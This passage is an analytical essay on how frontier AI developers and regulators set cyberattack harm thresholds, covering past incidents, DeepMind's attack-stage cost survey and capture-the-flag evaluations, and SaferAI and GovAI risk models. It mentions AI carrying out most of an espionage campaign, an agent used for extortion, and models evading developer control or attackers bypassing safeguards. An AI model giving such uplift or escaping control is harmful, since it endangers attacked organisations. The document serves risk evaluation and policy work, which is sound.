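Four of the six attacks caused losses above the states' financial threshold, but none came near OpenAI's. It would take 20 attacks as costly as NotPetya to reach $200 billion. The four largest losses add up to about $24 billion, even with the higher figure for WannaCry.

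A similar attack that caused more than $1 billion in losses would not necessarily fall under the state laws, because both require damage to property or loss of property. They define property to include intangible property but do not specify whether it includes profits lost when business is interrupted. The earlier California wording, "damage to rights in money or property", might have covered such losses more clearly. At Jaguar Land Rover, much of the estimated loss came from cars that the company never built. If courts decide that this is not lost property, the loss that counts under the laws might be less than $1 billion.

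The laws also count a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or if it has evaded the control of its developer or user. If criminals used a model to plan another Change Healthcare attack but directed each step themselves, the attack would not meet the definition, whatever it cost. The definition therefore excludes most of what evaluators mean by uplift in cybersecurity. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by contrast, expert-level assistance from a model is enough.

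Some cases will be hard to classify. Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, which Anthropic attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A court would have to decide whether the humans' share of the work amounted to meaningful oversight.

Requiring a single incident also excludes harm from large numbers of small crimes. Jackson and colleagues describe another 2025 case, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000 from each. If every victim had paid the maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of the states' level. But many small losses can together exceed the estimate for NotPetya. For 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded almost 860,000 complaints, with reported losses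 of about $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint.

### OpenAI's three skills

OpenAI also decided what to test by analyzing past cybersecurity incidents that involved severe harm. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), each of these incidents required three skills: discovering advanced exploits that are useful in real operations, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched a benchmark to each skill and treats strong results on all three as necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to count as High.

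OpenAI does not name the incidents alongside this claim or explain how it chose them. They can't meet the financial part of its own definition of severe harm, because no known cyberattack has caused close to $200 billion in damage. OpenAI must therefore be using a looser definition in this analysis, which it does not state there.

The six attacks fit the claim poorly. NotPetya comes closest, since it spread automatically and the attackers kept their access to M.E.Doc hidden for weeks, but they did not discover EternalBlue, the leaked exploit it used. The WannaCry attackers also relied on EternalBlue, and they were hardly consistent operators, since one researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address. The group that attacked Ukraine's grid in 2015 was patient and well organised, but it got in through emailed documents and operated the breakers manually. At Colonial Pipeline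 and Change Healthcare, the attackers logged in with stolen or leaked credentials. There is too little public information about the Jaguar Land Rover attack to judge it.

One possible defence is that OpenAI limits its claim to incidents that caused severe harm by one of the two routes in its High threshold: automated operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. A company that leaves a remote-access account without a second login step is arguably not a hardened target, so Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare may not belong in the analysis. But this limit makes the claim much less informative, because if OpenAI selects incidents that involved automation or newly discovered exploits, it will find that those skills mattered.

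OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach High because it lacked the required consistency, and that earlier models fell short on one or more of the three tests. That reasoning is sound only if an attacker needs all three skills. A model that was poor at finding new exploits would fail the first test. If it was good at running intrusions with stolen passwords, however, it could still help criminals repeat the Change Healthcare attack at many other companies and cause losses above $1 billion.

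### How far past attacks can guide a threshold

Even a complete list of past attacks would be weak evidence about the worst outcomes, because there have been few very large ones. Suppose attacks causing at least $200 billion of damage happen independently at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The chance of seeing none in 20 years is *e*^(−20*λ*), which is 5% when *λ* is about 0.15. Twenty years without such an attack is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one every seven years. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful if AI is making attackers more capable.

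The size of these losses is uncertain, as Cyence's early figure for NotPetya shows. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports can exaggerate particular threats to increase demand for security products. The estimates also cover different losses. UnitedHealth counted its own costs, while the Cyber Monitoring Centre included suppliers and dealers but only in the UK. These figures are therefore a weak basis for ranking Change Healthcare above Jaguar Land Rover.

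Attackers may also have done less damage than they could have. After the Colonial shutdown, DarkSide said that it wanted money and did not mean to cause problems for society, and it promised to check its partners' future targets. Criminals generally need victims who can pay, and states have to consider retaliation. If AI gives the same abilities to people without these reasons for restraint, past losses will be a poor guide to future ones. This objection is weaker for WannaCry and the 2016 attack on Kyiv, because the attackers seem to have been limited at least partly by their own mistakes, which a capable model might help an attacker avoid.

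OpenAI's framework allows for unprecedented harm. It tracks only "net new" dangers, which are those that could not have been caused at the same scale, for the same cost or by the same kind of attacker with the tools available in about 2021. An attack like NotPetya would qualify if a few amateurs carried it out, but not obviously if a state's intelligence service did. The Critical threshold concerns new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent", so by definition past losses can offer little help in assessing them.

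The alternative to using past attacks is to invent scenarios, whose losses can reach OpenAI's level. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes malware damaging 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaving 93 million people without power. It estimates the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The blackout affects about 400 times as many people as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, and lasts much longer. The scenario assumes that attackers could damage that many generators and that repairs would take weeks. Anyone who doubts those assumptions can reject the total. NotPetya's cost is also uncertain, but that attack did happen. An invented scenario can show that a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars is conceivable, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely one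 is.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes ways to use both kinds of evidence. It recommends graded scales of harm, for example with one band for up to 10 deaths and another for 11 to 100, and with damage ranging from $1 million to many billions. It cites an existing scale that was used to classify observed AI incidents. A graded scale would put the Ukrainian blackout, the Change Healthcare attack and a $200 billion disaster in different bands. The paper also observes that damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere, which is a problem for any fixed dollar amount.

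Raman and colleagues do not base their own cyber threshold on past losses, however. They base it on whether a model can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, whether it changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, and whether it exposes targets that attackers previously left alone. The standard can therefore be set without waiting for a disaster, and they argue explicitly for preventing intolerable harm before it first occurs. But evaluators must still decide how large a change in attackers' methods is too large.

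Jackson and colleagues instead propose using new incidents to test a model of risk. Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Such a network doesn't need a history of catastrophes, because experts can estimate the conditions that would lead to one. The test is whether the network, given the information available beforehand, would have predicted incidents such as the 17-victim extortion campaign or the Chinese espionage operation. Small incidents provide more tests because they are more common than disasters, but predicting them would not prove that the network was right about a $200 billion attack. Jackson and colleagues also accept that better estimates cannot settle how much harm is intolerable, which they consider a decision for society.

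## Google DeepMind's analysis of bottlenecks in the attack chain

Past attacks can also show where attackers spent most of their time and money, and therefore where AI could help them most. In March 2025, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed choosing and interpreting cyber evaluations on this basis in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger is a steep fall in the time, money or skill needed for stages that have been too slow, expensive or difficult for most attackers. Help with these bottlenecks may change who can attack and how often, while help with stages that were already easy and cheap changes little.

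### From recorded attacks to test challenges

Rodriguez and colleagues first selected a representative set of attacks. To judge which kinds were both likely and harmful, they used Google's Threat Intelligence Group's records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries. They chose seven types: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection (inserting database commands into a website's input fields), cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers) and zero-day attacks.

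To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues studied incident reports from Google's security firm Mandiant and then surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts. The survey covered 13 major attacks since 2010, including NotPetya, WannaCry and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, and divided each into seven standard stages. The experts estimated how many working days and how much direct spending a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. They priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

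| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponisation | Builds the exploit or malware | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses it to gain access or run code | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
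| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

Weaponisation was the most common bottleneck, with an average cost equal to about five months of the assumed salary. The final stage had a higher average cost, $525,000, almost entirely because of SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020. Without SolarWinds, that average falls to $16,500.

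The researchers then selected 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the security company Pattern Labs to test skills relevant to the bottlenecks. Some involve finding and exploiting flaws, while others involve evading detection software or working through a simulated network. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands in each attempt. Rodriguez and colleagues report 11 solved challenges in one place and 12 in another. Both counts include four of the 28 medium challenges and at most one of the 12 hard ones.

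The model succeeded in 209 of its 1,270 attempts (16%). Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% on malware development, 11% on information gathering and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Many failures came from simple syntax errors, generic strategies or repeated small variations on an approach that wasn't working.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a whole attack nor significantly assist a high-impact one. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a summary for a wider audience, extended this judgement to "present-day AI models" in general, although the published scores came from one model. Those scores were soon out of date. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the newer model scored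 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges.

### A worked example of stage costs

Suppose a criminal group plans to break into a company and hold its data to ransom. The stage costs below are invented, and the total is their sum.

| Stage | Without AI | Delivery ten times cheaper | Exploit development ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Exploit development | $120,000 | $120,000 | $12,000 |
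| Delivery | $10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Moving through the network | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Stealing and encrypting data | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $191,000 | $92,000 |

Making delivery ten times cheaper cuts the total cost of an attack by only 4.5%, while making exploit development ten times cheaper cuts it by 54%. With a budget of $1 million, the group could originally pay for five attacks. It can still pay for only five after the saving on delivery, but it can pay for ten after the saving on exploit development. The saving on exploit development also lets a smaller gang with $100,000 pay for one attack, which it could not afford before.

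If a stage makes up a share *s* of an attack's total cost and a model divides that stage's cost by *k*, the total falls by a fraction *s*(1 − 1/*k*). That fraction cannot exceed *s*, however good the model is at that stage.

Once exploit development costs $12,000, moving through the network becomes the most expensive stage, at 33% of the new total. Delivery costs the same as before, but its share has risen from 5% to 11%, so it now counts as a bottleneck under the 10% rule. A further tenfold improvement in exploit development would save only $10,800, so evaluators who kept testing that skill would be tracking something that mattered much less than before.

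Costs mainly determine who can afford an attack, but how often a group can attack may depend on its slowest stage. Suppose a group has specialists working on each stage in parallel. They can prepare two exploits a month, move through networks for six attacks a month, and handle more than six at every other stage. Making delivery ten times faster would not increase the number of attacks. Making exploit development ten times faster would raise it from two a month to six, the most the network specialists can handle. This improvement would triple the number of attacks and roughly halve the cost of each one.

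*Constraint Migration* (Phetmanee, 2026) proves that the output rate of a chain of stages rises only if every stage tied for slowest gets faster. If people must still do some stages at their old speed, the slowest of those stages limits the whole chain's output rate. The proof assumes fixed capacities and no queues, and Phetmanee does not test it on real operations.

Two surveys suggest that AI can help with much of an attack but not all of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adapts its diagram of the attack chain from Rodriguez and colleagues, concludes that AI can support attackers at several steps. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's effects on the security of critical infrastructure, attackers still need access to the target, ways to check that their methods work, and operational judgement. To attack industrial equipment, they also need engineering knowledge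 of the particular site. These needs could plausibly become the next bottlenecks.

### Turning stage costs into a threshold

Google DeepMind used this kind of reasoning in one of its thresholds. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier group of models, a model would reach this threshold if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks, with "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more".

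That standard is hard to meet. In the invented example, the total cost would have to fall from $200,000 to $20,000, but even free exploit development would leave $80,000 to pay. By the survey's average shares, AI that made the three most expensive stages free would save about 73% of the cost of an attack, and it would have to make the five most expensive free to reach 90%. A model could therefore remove the main bottleneck and let attackers strike far more often without reaching the threshold. That model would reach a threshold set at a 50% saving. Which figure is right depends on how many more attacks would follow and how much harm they would do, and this arithmetic doesn't measure either.

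By the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had replaced the tenfold figure with a standard based on additional expected harm, but it still used the cost of each attack stage to interpret test results. Experts had estimated these costs for past attacks, and the company had estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. The challenges were meant to indicate how much attackers could expect to save, on average, by using the model. Cybersecurity experts then reviewed the results and judged whether the model had reached the threshold.

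This adds information that a benchmark score alone lacks. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of challenges. One is good at developing exploits and halves the cost of that stage, which saves $60,000 in the example, or 30% of the total. The other halves the cost of delivery and saves $5,000, or 2.5%. The first model is much more useful to the group, despite the identical scores. The weakest part of the method is estimating cost savings from the challenges a model solves. A model that solves half the challenges for a stage may save much less than half the work if the unsolved ones represent the parts that take people longest.

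### What stage costs can miss

The cost estimates are subjective. Two experts estimated the costs of each of seven attacks, while one expert, with anonymous comments from a colleague, estimated the costs of each of the other six. Experts who assessed the same attack could revise their figures after seeing each other's reasoning, so any agreement between them was not fully independent. All ten experts worked for the same company. The sample consists of attacks that attackers managed to carry out, so it may underrepresent stages at which most attempts fail.

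The assumed salary affects which stages look expensive. Suppose the $120,000 for exploit development in the example paid for 60 days of work at $2,000 a day, while the $30,000 for moving through the network paid for 10 days of work and $10,000 of rented servers. If the group's specialists earned a tenth as much, each stage would cost $12,000, and exploit development would no longer stand out. Measuring difficulty in dollars also makes sense only if the attacker can buy the necessary skill. A Google expert's cost is a poor guide to the difficulty for an amateur who could not complete the stage at any price, so the survey is better suited to measuring savings for skilled groups than help for novices.

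Judging AI's help by the cost of each stage also undervalues stealth. Operational security, Gemini 2.0 Flash's best skill, matters mostly during installation and command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the average attack's cost, so even perfect help would save little by that measure. Rodriguez and colleagues warn, however, that evaluators often underestimate how much AI could help attackers avoid detection and keep their access. They may be right, because an attacker who is discovered can lose everything already spent. If a $200,000 attack succeeds one time in four, the average cost of each success is $800,000. If better concealment raises the success rate to one in two, that average falls to $400,000, even though no stage becomes cheaper.

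Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a similar but smaller study, praises the framework's data and detail but criticises it for leaving out both "softer" work, such as money laundering, and the changing balance between attackers and defenders. The institute expects an advance in AI to increase attacks significantly only if it helps with every rate-limiting step and helps attackers more than defenders, and even then a reaction such as retaliation could limit the increase. For example, the institute predicts only marginal growth in denial-of-service attacks that simply flood a network, because attackers are short of easily hijacked machines and profitable, unprotected targets, and AI would do little to change either shortage.

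Attackers may also use AI for things that past attackers never tried. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) suggests that an AI agent could go through a victim's documents, images and recordings to find the most profitable way to exploit that victim. Criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim cost too much. A survey of past attacks therefore gives such tailoring no weight, just as an inflation basket leaves out goods that nobody can afford. Rodriguez and colleagues intend their basket to include expected future attacks and to change over time, but their cost survey covers only past attacks.

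Even among familiar attacks, an average can obscure a dangerous change. If AI cut the cost of one of the seven types by 90% and left the rest unchanged, the average saving would be about 13%, but attackers could switch to the cheaper type.

Adding up stages is most doubtful when one model carries out the whole attack, as the strongest models could do in simulations by late 2026. Such a model removes effort that may not belong to any stage, such as handoffs between specialists. It also needs to keep a long operation on course, an ability that no single-stage test measures.

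Google DeepMind had anticipated part of this problem by the time it tested Gemini 3 Pro. The 50 original challenges tested individual bottlenecks, so the company helped develop harder ones that simulated complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of these 13 new challenges from start to finish, although it solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges that tested single bottlenecks. The new challenges were longer and more realistic, so length alone may not explain the difference.

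The scoring method may explain some of it. Google DeepMind ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once. A model that passes a stage one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If an attack had four such stages and allowed no retries, the model would complete it once in 10,000 runs on average. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, but each retry may alert the defenders.

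Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiplied estimated success rates for the stages of an attack on a corporate network and got an 8.4% chance of completing it (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the AI Security Institute's cyber range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, about seven times that rate. The paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question.

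Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The stage estimates are adapted from a 2025 model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, so they do not measure what Claude Mythos Preview can do at each stage. They also include a 60% chance of gaining initial access, which Mythos Preview has from the start in the range. Without that step, the product of the estimates rises to about 14%, still less than a quarter of the range result. The lack of active defenders in the range could explain some of the remaining gap. To test the stage-by-stage method properly, evaluators would need to measure the same AI model on each stage and on the whole attack, against the same defences.

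## Quantitative models of harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Quantitative risk models are meant to estimate how many more cyberattacks AI would lead to and how much damage they would do. The costs of an attack's stages show only which attacks AI could make cheaper. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed models for cyberattacks, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has modelled computer worms.

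### From a test score to expected harm

The simplest model multiplies four inputs:

expected harm per year = *N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attackers who try a given kind of attack, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage per success. To isolate the effect of AI, modellers estimate the inputs with and without it and subtract the result without AI from the result with it. Anterola and colleagues do this for each route to harm and add up the differences.

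An AI model that lets novices complete attacks they could not manage before raises *N*. One that speeds up experts or runs attacks unattended raises *A*, and better exploits and concealment raise *P*. *D* rises if AI helps attackers take on larger victims. Because the four inputs are multiplied together, a 50% rise in each makes the expected harm about five times as large.

Modellers use expert judgement to estimate a risk model's inputs from benchmark scores, since no dataset links those scores to a quantity such as the number of ransomware gangs. They describe a task that an AI model can solve and ask experts what each input would be if attackers had that AI model.

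Suppose that ransomware groups attack mid-sized companies and that experts give the following estimates. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Without AI | With AI, best estimate | With AI, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 150 | 75 to 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 | 20 to 80 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million to $4 million |
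| Harm per year | $100 million | $1.2 billion | $75 million to $19.2 billion |

On the best estimates, AI adds $1.1 billion of harm a year. But each input could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and because the inputs are multiplied, the highest possible product is 256 times the lowest, which is below the harm without AI.

If the errors in the four inputs are independent, the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. Suppose also that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The 90% range for the total then runs from $300 million to $4.8 billion, still a 16-fold spread. The average outcome is about $1.7 billion, which is above the best estimate because the high outcomes lie further from the centre than the low ones. If the errors are related, perhaps because an expert overrates AI on every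 input, the range widens again. Modellers usually calculate such ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values for the inputs and multiplies each set.

### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between benchmark scores and risk on a single step of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted phishing emails to enter the network of a large American company. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would then create and deploy malware successfully. Professional forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI.

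The scores came from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that was the hardest challenge its AI model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per challenge to make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. Seven completed the exercise, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

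The experts estimated that models at the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They estimated that a model that could solve the hardest challenges would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Most of that range came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group argued that such a model would help many criminals a great deal because their technical skills are limited. The other thought the challenges were too tidy to be very informative about malware development, which involves many connected problems.

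The discussions seem to have widened this split. On the fourth challenge, initial estimates ranged from 40% to 60% in one group and from 32% to 35% in the other. After talking, the first group moved up to between 55% and 60%, while the second settled on 33%. With so few people, grouping them differently might have produced a different result. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more capture-the-flag challenges would not resolve the disagreement, and recommended uplift studies instead.

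### SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from one step to whole attacks. It used nine scenarios built around five levels of attacker, based on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
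| Professional individual | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing login details to sell |
| Criminal group | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| Mid-level state | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
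| Leading state | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Espionage |

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers split it into the tactics it requires, taken from the 14 in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They assume that each tactic either works or fails, and that the attack needs all of them. They therefore multiply together each tactic's chance of working, given that the previous one worked. If an attack needs six tactics and each works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 26% of the time. If AI raises each tactic's chance to 90%, the attack succeeds 53% of the time.

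The estimates without AI came from threat reports and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. For the estimates with AI, the researchers used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. They considered a model that matched the best results available to them in October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench) and a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in both.

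Getting human estimates was slow. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which alone required 50 sets of estimates from each of them. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts gave their estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them.

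For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. Each run of the simulation drew all its inputs from the same expert, human or simulated, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stayed together.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. The largest proportional increase was for phishing by amateurs. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical model. The researchers compared the logarithms of the inputs' increases to find out which inputs mattered most. In the invented example above, this method attributes 16% of the rise to the number of groups and 28% to each of the other inputs. No input was consistently the most important across SaferAI's scenarios, and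 the number of attempts per attacker never was.

The phishing result is only weakly connected to the test scores. Neither benchmark measures social engineering (manipulating people), which is central to phishing. The simulated experts justified the increase by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and research individuals, an argument they could have made without seeing a score.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce expected harm. The reason given in the simulated experts' responses was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and so lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore be due more to the method than to AI.

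The one scenario that both panels estimated gives another reason for caution. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were as much as 70% lower. If all three quantities were 70% too low, the estimate of total harm would be too low by a factor of 37. The humans did predict a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

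The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. Their average for total harm was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes, so a few very high values strongly influenced it. One expert, apparently overlooking the starting value, gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it. Even if the panels agreed, both could be wrong. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a more rigorous framework for evaluating panels of language models.

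Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models don't account for improvements in defences, and they assume attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards. The scores have also become outdated quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed even the institute's revised trend for cyber ability. The modellers' forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* says they are adding other kinds of evidence, including cyber ranges and incident records.

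### GovAI's model of computer worms

A commenter on that post suspected that asking experts directly about the final outcome would work better than building a model. Halstead and Righetti (2026) did both in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which covers worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The main bottleneck for such worms is what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which takes control of widely used software with high privileges and requires no action from the victim.

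The model has three inputs for each class of attacker: capability, willingness and damage. Multiplying capability by willingness gives *p*, the chance that the class launches a major worm in a given year. The chance that at least one class does so is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. For example, if criminal groups had a 10% chance and mid-level states 20%, the combined chance would be 28%. At $10 billion per worm, the expected harm would be $2.8 billion. The model stops at the first major attack, since that attack might inspire imitators or lead companies to improve their defences.

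Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between July 2025 and January 2026, 21 people answered the first round and 17 the second. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months, and anyone could download the AI model without safeguards. The researchers supplied the damage estimates themselves, ranging from $1 billion to $150 billion per attack.

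In the model, this ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The 90% range for each group's estimate of that damage spans one to two orders of magnitude. The direct questions produced these median answers:

| Forecast for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the AI ability | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the AI ability |
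|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The answers are more consistent about the relative increase in harm than about its level. The answers to both questions imply that AI makes the risk roughly two to five times as large. But when Halstead and Righetti converted the probabilities that assume no further AI progress into annual damage from the first major worm, they got $2.4 billion for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters, far below the $15 billion and $10 billion in the table. One question covers only very large worms, but those should account for most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti consider the higher figures implausible because the historical average is about $1 billion a year.

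Respondents may also have expected the specified ability too late. The median expert expected AI to reach it in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. By mid-2026, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a model at the level of Claude Mythos, released openly and without safeguards, would already qualify.

### Working backwards to a threshold

A model of this kind can produce a capability threshold once someone decides how much added harm is tolerable. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) cite aviation as an example, where the US regulator requires that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, proposes calculating the probability that an AI system will exceed a given level of harm within a set period.

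Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most $400 million a year to the harm in the ransomware example, and experts estimate the four inputs for models of increasing ability. A model's ability is measured by the time a human would need to complete the hardest task it can solve. These numbers are also invented, and the last row is the model from the earlier table.

| Hardest task solved | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
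|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100 | 22 | 6% | $1 million | $32 million |
| 2 hours | 110 | 25 | 8% | $1.2 million | $164 million |
| 5 hours | 130 | 30 | 9% | $1.5 million | $427 million |
| 10 hours | 150 | 40 | 10% | $2 million | $1.1 billion |

On the best estimates, the limit falls between the two-hour and five-hour tasks, so a cautious developer would add safeguards once its model could solve tasks longer than two hours.

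If the regulator instead wants 95% confidence that the added harm will stay below $400 million, every model in the table would need safeguards. With the same uncertainty as before, the total harm could be four times the best estimate, so even the weakest model could add $428 million. Experts might be more certain about weak models than strong ones, which would weaken this result. Still, the required level of confidence can move the threshold as much as a large difference in ability does.

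Murray and colleagues suggest including safeguards in the same calculation by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the model's abilities. They omitted this term because attackers could still bypass the safeguards of the time. If only a quarter of attackers could get such access to the strongest model in the example, and the added harm fell in proportion, that harm would be $275 million. The developer could then release the model without exceeding the limit, but its case for doing so would depend on safeguards.

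Halstead and Righetti argue that developers should count harm only for about 6 to 12 months after a model's release, because by then attackers can probably get a similar model without safeguards. Over six months, the strongest model's added harm would be $550 million instead of $1.1 billion. This approach is reasonable for measuring what one company's safeguards can achieve, but it does not capture the total harm to society as each new generation of models spreads.

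A limit for one kind of attack also does not determine the limits for others. A regulator would have to divide a total allowance among phishing, ransomware, sabotage and so on, and SaferAI's nine scenarios do not cover every kind of attack. A limit in dollars depends on absolute levels of harm, and the worm survey's estimates of these were much less consistent than its estimates of relative increases. A limit such as "no more than twice the current risk" would avoid part of this problem, but it would permit far more added damage where the existing risk is high.

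### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Goemans and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet check cyber risk against a number, so the main claim in their inability template contains no number. The modellers' results partly support that view. Two panels using the same method differed by more than a factor of ten on some estimates, and the worm survey produced very different answers to similar questions. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that numbers can convey more confidence than the evidence justifies. SaferAI's companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), accepts that quantitative methods are not always feasible or appropriate, and describes a middle course in which assessors attach numbers to qualitative ratings.

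Modellers reply that a threshold stated in words also depends on an estimate of harm. A developer that adds safeguards only when its model raises data analysts to the level of apprentices has assumed that smaller improvements do tolerable damage. If it never states how much damage it expects, nobody can correct the estimate. Barrett and colleagues also had trouble interpreting some of the words in the template. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to prove wrong, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage would prompt a review if it never appeared in annual figures.

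That argument works better for common attacks than for rare ones. Suppose the annual chance of a $10 billion worm is one of the experts' two figures, 12% or 41%. A year without such a worm is only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one. It would take eight consecutive years without one to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, and by then the AI models would have changed many times. Even a tenfold rise in ransomware losses could have other causes, and better defences could hide the effect of AI.

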